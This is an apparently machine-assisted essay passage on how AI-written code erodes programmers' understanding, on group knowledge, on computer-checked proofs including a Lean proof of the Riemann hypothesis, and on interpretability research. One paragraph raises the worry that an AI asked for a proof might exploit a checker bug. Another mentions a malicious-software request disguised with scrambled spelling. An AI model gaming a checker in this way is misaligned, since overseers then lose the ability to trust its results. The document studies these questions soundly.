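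The best and worst scores are far apart, but the groups are very small. Other studies found similar patterns. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the students who understood the application better went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the other students after writing some of it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted them automatically answered 62% correctly. Even the more careful group scored below the average for students who had used the limited chatbot.

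People chose these habits themselves, and those who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming. To find out whether the habits improve understanding, researchers would have to assign them at random.

### Asking AI to explain the code

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking an AI to explain code helps people understand it. Twenty students, all treated as novices, read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines that the researchers had prepared, and half of the students could use Google's Gemini chatbot. While reading, every student wore a small motor on the arm or shoulder that vibrated every few seconds, and had to press a button each time. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention.

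The students took 11% longer to respond when they had used AI, even with typing time excluded. They were still about 7% slower during the quiz, when the AI was no longer available. But they didn't rate the work as any harder, and their quiz scores were practically the same, at 3.22 out of four with AI and 3.23 without.

Reading an explanation, comparing it with the code and deciding whether to trust it may take more attention than reading the code alone. The questions were too easy to reveal much benefit from explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. Students got full marks on about half the programs even without help. About a quarter of the students mostly read the explanations instead of the code, and one said they had missed vital information as a result.

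All these experiments used small programs. The largest had 3,818 lines, and the Linux kernel has about 8,500 times as many. The sessions lasted a couple of hours at most. The models that wrote code in Oertel's, Balepur's and Shen and Tamkin's experiments were far behind the best available in late 2026. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could increase cognitive debt, because people would have fewer reasons to step in, or reduce it, because the code would be closer to what people expect.

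The effect on people's understanding of large programs is hard to predict. Developers of a large system haven't written most of its code, so generating their own share with AI may make less difference to what they know. But they can often ask the colleague who wrote another part, and if that colleague generated it without reading it closely, there may be nobody who can explain it.

### What programmers do about it

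Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by working programmers, for ways to prevent or reduce cognitive debt. One common rule is that nobody may add code to a project until they can explain it, including how it might fail and why they chose that approach. One source describes setting up an AI agent to quiz developers about the generated code and block the change until they can answer.

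Some programmers generate only as much code as they can review in one sitting, while others write the outline of each function themselves and let the AI fill it in. Some insist that people take particular responsibility for code that handles logins, payments or the deletion of data. To recover understanding they have lost, some teams hold regular walkthroughs of generated code, and others have two developers retype a complicated algorithm while discussing it. One suggested audit is to pick files that change often and check whether two engineers can explain each one.

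The participants in Oertel's experiment described similar habits. Eleven were more willing to use AI for code that was simple, unimportant or easy to check, and seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time. Seven avoided it for hobby projects or when learning something new.

Requiring an explanation seems sensible, since it reveals gaps in understanding that passing tests can hide. But the evidence for these practices comes from programmers' own accounts, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether they work in real projects. Most of the practices also use up some of the time that AI saves. Several sources list deadlines as a cause of cognitive debt, and a team under deadline pressure may drop these practices first.

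### The comparison with compilers

Storey reports the view that programmers often don't need to understand code written by AI, just as managers have always had to trust their teams. Compilers are an encouraging precedent, since most programmers never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their source code. Perhaps they could treat AI-written code the same way, and understand only its interfaces and tests.

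Relying on code without knowing how it works is reasonable when the code has a short, complete specification. A function that sorts names has to return the same names in alphabetical order, and anyone can check a result without knowing how the function produced it. Parnas's modules were meant to hide this kind of detail. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, reports that 12 of 13 accounts describe no longer asking senior colleagues about matters such as syntax or which library to use. They still ask about business rules, project conventions and design. Programmers may be moving to a higher level of abstraction, as they did when compilers freed them from writing machine instructions.

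The comparison between an AI and a compiler is weaker when the request is ambiguous. Suppose a shop asks an AI for a program that gives "10% off orders over €100". A customer who spends €150 saves €15 if the discount applies to the whole order, but only €5 if it applies to the part above €100. Someone writing the program by hand has to choose, and the compiler then translates that choice. An AI may choose without mentioning it, leaving the shop's policy recorded only in code that nobody has read. A test with a €150 order would reveal the choice, but whoever writes the test has to know which answer is right. If the AI also writes the test, it may make the same assumption there.

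A track record is also a better reason to trust a compiler than to trust an AI model. A compiler applies the same rules to every program, so its success on millions of programs is good evidence that it will translate the next one correctly. A model's track record is useful but weaker evidence, because each request may require it to make new decisions.

Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code and can produce the machine instructions again at any time, whereas those who use an AI usually keep the generated code and may lose the conversation that explains it. A team could instead keep a detailed specification and generate the code again after each change. But the specification would have to include the discount rule and every other choice that matters, so for a large program it could itself become long and hard to understand.

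How much this lack of understanding matters also depends on who makes the next change. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away before asking students to extend their games, because people sometimes have to work without one, such as during an outage or on confidential code. A programmer who still has a capable agent may be able to repair a program they don't understand, but they would still have to notice that the program was doing the wrong thing. Tests can miss problems that nobody thought of, such as a leak of secret data through timing. A machine-checked proof can establish that code meets its specification in every case, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification is what people want.

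## Systems and proofs that no single person understands

A group can keep a large system working even if no member understands all of it, provided the members know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory in the 1980s. For example, if one partner in a couple remembers birthdays and the other remembers when to service the car, each can ask the other, so neither has to remember more than their own share and roughly what the other knows.

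Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) tested how couples share the work of remembering, using 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their own partner and others with somebody else's. The pairs studied the material together without talking, then each person recalled it alone. Real couples remembered more than pairs of strangers, presumably because each partner left some topics to the other. But when the researchers told the pairs who should remember which topics, the strangers did better than the couples. The imposed division may have clashed with the one the couples already had.

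Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either in groups of three or individually. A week later, groups of three built one from memory, and those who had trained together made fewer mistakes than those who had trained apart. Linux has too many developers for them all to learn who knows what, so they keep a written list of who maintains each part.

### Knowing on someone else's authority

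The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can come to know something by asking a colleague and believing the answer. His main premise is that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe something, then A has good reason to believe it too, even if A couldn't follow B's reasons. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because nobody has the time or ability to check most of what they rely on, and a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will be wrong more often than one who defers to experts.

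Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed the results. No author could have done all this alone in one lifetime, and some wouldn't have known how the others arrived at a particular number.

Suppose one engineer measures how fast a chip's transistors switch. A second trusts her measurement and calculates that the adder will finish within one clock tick. A third trusts that calculation, along with a colleague's report that the memory is fast enough, and concludes that the processor will run at full speed. None of them has all the evidence for this conclusion. Hardwig thought we must accept either that the third engineer knows it without having the evidence, or that the group knows it although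 no member does. If we reject both, we have to say that nobody knows it, which would also rule out much of modern scientific knowledge.

The obvious objection is that nobody then understands why the processor runs at full speed. The third engineer would have to ask the others what would happen if the chip ran 20 degrees hotter. Hardwig largely grants this, since he allows that people may know things secondhand without fully understanding them. His argument justifies relying on the processor, but it doesn't enable anyone to explain or change it.

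### Does it matter that nobody knows the whole?

In an IEEE Spectrum column, the engineer Robert Lucky describes meeting a young chip designer whose latest prototype had more than two billion transistors. When Lucky asked how anyone could design something so complex, the designer said he had a large collection of ready-made cells and very good software. Other people had dealt with the electrical details inside the cells, and the software applied rules that many engineers had learned over the years, "intricacies none of them know except collectively".

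Lucky finds this reassuring. An engineer will never know all of engineering but doesn't have to. Lucky recommends knowing something about every layer, a good deal about one's own, and even more about some niche within it.

In February 2026 the software engineer Lorin Hochstein summarised a disagreement about whether it matters that nobody knows how a whole system works. Simon Wardley, who writes about business strategy, thought it dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanisms underneath. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, thought AI was too useful to give up for this reason. Bruce Perens, an early leader of the open-source movement, replied in effect that Wardley's fear had already come true, because many programmers have wrong ideas about how modern processors and operating systems work. Hochstein also cited Louis Bucciarelli, who studied how engineers design things and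 held that no one person can understand the whole telephone system.

Hochstein thought all four were right, and they can be, because they describe different gaps in understanding. Each part of the telephone system probably has somebody who understands it. The people who design processors mostly have an accurate picture of how they work, even though Perens's programmers don't. Wardley's warning applies most strongly when nobody understands a part, as can happen with generated code that nobody has read. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of trust then ends with someone who has no good reasons to pass on.

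A group with an expert on every part of a system can still get stuck when the problem lies in how the parts interact. In Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, Hochstein describes what happens when an unexpected interaction causes a large online service to fail. Engineers who each know one component have to quickly work out how the components normally fit together before they can see what has gone wrong. He thinks companies should treat this as a skill to study and practise. That seems right, and it is a better response than asking every engineer to learn the whole system.

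### People overrate what they understand

People who rely on others may not notice how little they themselves know. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published 12 studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, they taught 16 graduate students at Yale to rate their understanding on a scale from one to seven, using a crossbow to show what a one, a four and a seven meant. The students then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as how a sewing machine works.

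Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of each of four devices, from a set that included a zip, a flush toilet and a helicopter, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell after the explanation and again after the question. Their ratings of what they now knew went back up after they read an expert's explanation, so they hadn't simply become more modest about everything.

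Undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university showed the same pattern. People's confidence fell much less when the researchers tested them on countries' capitals, and hardly at all for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. People overrated their understanding of devices most when many of the parts were visible. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people can often work out what a part does while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they carry in their heads.

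Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they thought scientists had explained it, even though they hadn't been given the explanation. The researchers described invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows, and told some participants that scientists had fully explained them and others that scientists had not. The effect disappeared when the explanation was a military secret.

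These results are a reason to doubt people's estimates of how many colleagues understand a system. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees, for example, thought that about 20% of a team understands its whole system, but nobody asked that 20% to write out how the system works.

### Checking a proof one step at a time

A group can also rely on something that no expert has understood, if a machine can check it. This works best in mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

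Each step of a computer-checked proof has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as "if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true". To check a step, even the 900,000th, a program needs only that step, the earlier results it uses and the list of rules, whatever the purpose of the proof. Individual steps don't have to get harder to check as a proof grows, so a proof that is 1,000 times longer takes roughly 1,000 times as long to check.

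Lean, a language that many mathematicians now use to write computer-checked proofs, has a small program called the kernel that checks each step. The kernel rejects any invalid step, so people need to trust the kernel and the rules it applies, but not the person or program that wrote the proof.

The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious ones for many years, but AI models proved good at finding them, and discoveries rose briefly in 2026. Some worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen one try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers by different authors, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false statement.

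### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers discussed unreadable proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, too many for anyone to check by hand, and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check them.

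Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, he said, a proof was surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read it through and see that it worked. Now mathematicians had to trust that a machine had run correctly, which is more like trusting an experiment. He imagined Martians who begin to accept results merely because a brilliant mathematician vouches for them, and argued that relying on a computer had the same logical form.

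Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Formal checking has strengthened Teller's case. The Martians in Thomas Tymoczko's thought experiment had to rely on a mathematician's reputation, whereas anyone can now run a proof of the four-colour theorem through a checker, as Georges Gonthier did in 2005.

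Human readers cannot always fully verify a proof. Hales proved in 1998 that the way greengrocers stack fruit is the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain he was right, so he led a project, completed in 2014, to produce a formal proof that a computer could check. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, turned to the same kind of checking in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to verify his argument. Half a year later, the check confirmed that his proof was correct.

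However, Tymoczko was right that something is missing. The mathematician Terence Tao points out, in interviews summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof. Mathematicians know that four colours are enough, but no one can give a short reason why.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function turns one complex number into another, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. For example, a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate must be less than 550, and a similar limit applies however far one counts.

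On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof had no accompanying paper and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to read it.

The next day Lean's users certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the files compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Several independent checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check in which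 one program went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected the same day. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The last complaint is weak, because the same is true of most long proofs that people write, and Hales's referees were never more than 99% certain of his proof. The proof is correct, but the complaint about understanding was fair.

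### How much of the length was necessary

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks and others. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in under four weeks.

Alpöge had already admitted that the original was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes an earlier attempt by volunteers to delete the unused material. Removing everything the final theorems didn't use would have saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. So this proof used more than nine-tenths of its lines, although nearly all of them were unnecessary for proving the theorem.

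Sernau got further by rewriting. He expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications and then condensed it again. This exposed redundant steps. Modules usually help people by hiding details, but here they had also hidden most of the redundancy. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

The first version of a proof can be hundreds of times longer than it needs to be, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is. Nobody knows how much shorter this proof could get. ITHome quotes an outside developer as saying his own version was about 70% complete at 35,000 lines.

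A reader has to know more than the 76,000 lines, because both versions build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which has roughly 2.5 million lines by ITHome's comparison. The shortest version is also harder to read than the edition Sernau's team released for people, which has more explanation and about 300,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that even a shortened computer proof is different from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

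Before the proof appeared, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in an interview that people might fail to understand such a proof because it was badly explained or because it was too complex to read in a lifetime. Since this proof has been shortened, bad explanation seems to be most of the problem here.

### What mathematicians understand of it so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first is an estimate that puts an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line at 1/2 would contradict that bound. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. Number theorists understand the last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate, which draws on several specialised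 fields.

The explanations written so far also stop there. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to 13 simpler statements but doesn't prove them. Holtz's shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no person has fully reviewed them.

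Alpöge wrote that he was not an expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Litt as saying that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet.

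Mathematicians can already use the estimate as a module with a known interface, without knowing why it is true. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects people to make progress on such proofs by splitting them up and studying one piece at a time. This has a good chance of working, since the proof is only a couple of weeks old and people have barely started studying it.

Some philosophers think the word "proof" is wrong until then. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Their view is close to Tymoczko's and describes well what many mathematicians want from their work. But it would be odd to say that nobody has proved the hypothesis when anyone with a computer can confirm that it follows from the axioms. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis has a proof but lacks an explanation.

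The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They require every submission to the 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest that this could help, since their students discovered gaps in their understanding when they had to give explanations. But those students also had to answer a question they hadn't prepared for, and an author recording a video can avoid such questions.

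### Whether the statement is the right one

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement is what they wanted to know. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives this as one reason for further tests when AI has written the code. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and the post says that in many cases nobody has systematically run these tests on them.

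A small mistake in a definition can change what a formal proof proves. For example, the zeta function can be defined as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, but only where the real part of s is greater than 1. Elsewhere the sum has no value in Lean's sense, and Lean sets such sums to zero by convention. If someone used this definition everywhere, the function would be zero wherever the real part of s is less than 1. A few lines of Lean could then disprove the "Riemann hypothesis" stated with this definition, and every checker would correctly accept the disproof.

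Alpöge's proof avoids this danger because other people wrote the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they defined the function and stated the hypothesis for Mathlib. The statement is only a few lines long, specialists had examined it carefully, and two programs confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved. Some people had to understand those few lines, but nobody had to understand the 17 million lines of the proof.

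Software seldom has a short specification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a formal proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. It assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly, and the specification didn't cover timing. A program could therefore still steal data from a computer running seL4 by measuring how long operations take, as the Spectre attacks later did on other systems, without contradicting the proof.

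## What researchers have understood inside neural networks

Klein and colleagues could verify seL4 because people had written both the program and a statement of what it should do. For a language model, nobody can state exactly what counts as a good reply, and nobody wrote the procedures that produce one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those procedures from the trained network, much as reverse engineers work out a chip's purpose from its wiring.

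### What engineers know already

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains units and an attention mechanism, which copies information from one token's position to another's. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers for each token, so any layer can affect any later one. Engineers choose this structure, so they know it exactly.

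Engineers also know the training rule. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that they start with random parameters, have the network predict the next word of a text, and use an algorithm to nudge the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. The algorithm repeats this trillions of times. After training, engineers can read every parameter and record each unit's activation (the number it outputs) for any prompt.

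Jonas and Kording had equally complete records of the 6502 processor and still couldn't find its design in them. Similarly, biologists found that a full map of a tiny worm's neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what each number in the program meant, because they had a reason for including it. Training adjusts a language model's numbers to improve its predictions, but leaves no record of how those numbers improve them.

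### A small network that adds on a circle

Researchers understand some very small networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network with about 227,000 parameters. It received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so anyone can check them all.

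The researchers noticed wave patterns in the parameters that handle the two numbers. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding the angles for a and b gives the point for a + b. Since a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder comes out automatically, as it does on a clock. The network adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

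cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right. One circle isn't enough, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, since a wrong answer that scores almost 1 on one circle scores lower on the others.

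When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, the network failed, while removing the other frequencies did no harm. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. It is a faithful summary in Gurushankar and Grover's sense, and a person can follow it a few variables at a time. A trained network can therefore be more like the adder than the long list of hardware definitions.

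This account left it unclear how the network multiplied sines and cosines, since its units can't multiply directly. In 2024, Yip and colleagues proposed that the network gets these products by approximating the area under a curve, with each unit adding one thin slice. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that some other small networks learned a different procedure for the same task, so an explanation of one network may not fit another.

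Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many parameters as this network, and it does far more than one kind of sum. People who study language models can't hope to find a single formula, so they first need to find parts they can study separately.

### Five features in two units

The obvious parts of a network to study are its individual units, but in many networks a single unit responds to things that seem unrelated. For example, a well-known unit in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name. A network can store more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units, which they call superposition.

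Suppose a network has two units and has to represent five topics. It can give each topic a direction in the plane, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rain | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Chess | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Paris | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Salt | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Later units read a topic back by multiplying the two activations by that topic's two numbers and adding the results. A text about cats gives a score of 1 for cats, 0.31 each for rain and salt, and −0.81 each for chess and Paris. If the later units subtract 0.31 from each score and turn negative results into zero, only the score for cats stays above zero, at 0.69.

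This fails when a text is about both cats and chess. Adding their rows gives activations of 0.19 and 0.59, the same pattern that rain produces at 62% strength. The later units would detect rain instead of cats and chess.

If each of five topics appears in one text in 100, independently of the others, two or more will appear together in only about one text in 1,000. If each appears in half of all texts, this happens 81% of the time. Superposition should therefore help only when features are rare, and Elhage and colleagues found this when they trained small networks to store 20 features in five units. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, with some interference between them.

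The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units, so adding units creates much more room.

Superposition makes a unit a poor chunk. An activation of 0.31 in unit 1 could mean that the text is about rain, about salt or slightly about cats, and nobody can tell which without looking at unit 2. Elhage and colleagues want to decompose networks into features so that people can reason about them "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

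### Searching for better units

From 2023, the main tool for finding features was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They record the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x, while the model processes a large amount of text. The autoencoder turns each x into a much longer list f, in which most entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training reduces the total of two penalties:

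(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The second penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once, and the number λ sets the strength of this penalty. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have five entries, one for each topic, and would rebuild a text about salt with just one of them. To label an entry, people read the texts in which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common.

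A sparse autoencoder can't undo every confusion. Given the text about cats and chess, it would also pick rain, because one entry at 0.62 is penalized less than two entries at 1.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early excitement about these features faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Common measures of quality can also be misleading, because even a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, may score well on them.

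Features are often narrower than people want. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed with the word "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve and found none. Larger sets of features tended to split such ideas even more finely. A general feature can also exclude cases that have their own specific features, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

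### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model to find out how a network gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The replacement model is a copy of the network with features in place of the ordinary units. They trained the features to reproduce what the units add to the running list of numbers, with as few features active at once as possible. Each feature takes its input from the list at one layer and can add to the list at every later layer. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

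The researchers then study one prompt at a time. They correct the replacement model's errors by adding the missing amounts as separate "error nodes", and fix attention to the original model's values for that prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, and one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. The features, tokens, errors and outputs are the nodes of a graph, and these effects are its connections.

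The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group features that play the same role. On a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features responded to that word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered. Researchers have to make these groups, or chunks, by hand or, in some newer work such as *ADAG* (2026), with software.

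*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Both groups then activated features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

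A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They had grouped and labeled the features before measuring these effects.

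The result seems to hold for prompts other than the one about Dallas. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features for 100 prompts about capitals, and found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the prompts.

### A different way to add

The same method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features combines the 6 and the 9 and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. Another set estimates the sum at around 92. Together they make 95 more likely. The graph contains nothing like the ripple-carry adder's row of stages, so an engineer who looked for carries would not find them.

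Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of particular features. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, which ends in the same digit as 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit and the approximate size follow separate paths, but it did not predict every answer.

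Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers below 100 and see exactly when it is active. Even so, they mislabelled several features when they had only examples of text to go by. For instance, they thought a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They expected such mistakes to be much more common with vaguer subjects, such as the many features involved in refusing a request.

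### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand one circuit, even for a prompt of tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours and a quarter succeed, one satisfying account takes about 12 hours of work.

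The features miss some of the model's activity. The reconstruction error, which is the share of variation in the units' activity that the features fail to account for, was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller research model. Without the corrections for each prompt, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time in a test that excluded the easiest prompts.

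People also have to leave things out to make a graph readable. Ameisen and colleagues measured this for one graph, about an acronym, using completeness, which is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the explanation to 27 nodes loses about 40% of it, and 27 nodes are still far more than a person can relate at once. Grouping nodes helps, but it hides more detail.

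Holding attention fixed causes a different kind of failure. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, and it chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered B because a feature for the correct option was active there, but it did not show how the model had identified that option, which depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic published a few months later, describes a way to add steps that depend on attention to the graphs.

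The error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism researchers are looking for. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

### Single units reconsidered

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had given up on single units too soon. He had helped develop the theory of superposition. He looked again at the unit for cats and cars and concluded that it detects a pointed shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks units usually start with one idea and grow related branches. One unit in a language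 model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, one researcher could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counted each unit's positive and negative activity as separate items. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary estimates that about 90% of these items have one main job, 7% have two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

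Zvi points out that these figures don't measure a jump from 2% to 90%, because the models and the standards differ. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. The label "pointed things" describes a real pattern if it predicts new cases, but with enough effort, someone can find a phrase that covers almost any list of examples.

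In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), another Goodfire paper. They had AI agents write short descriptions of units in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checked whether the descriptions predicted the units' behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

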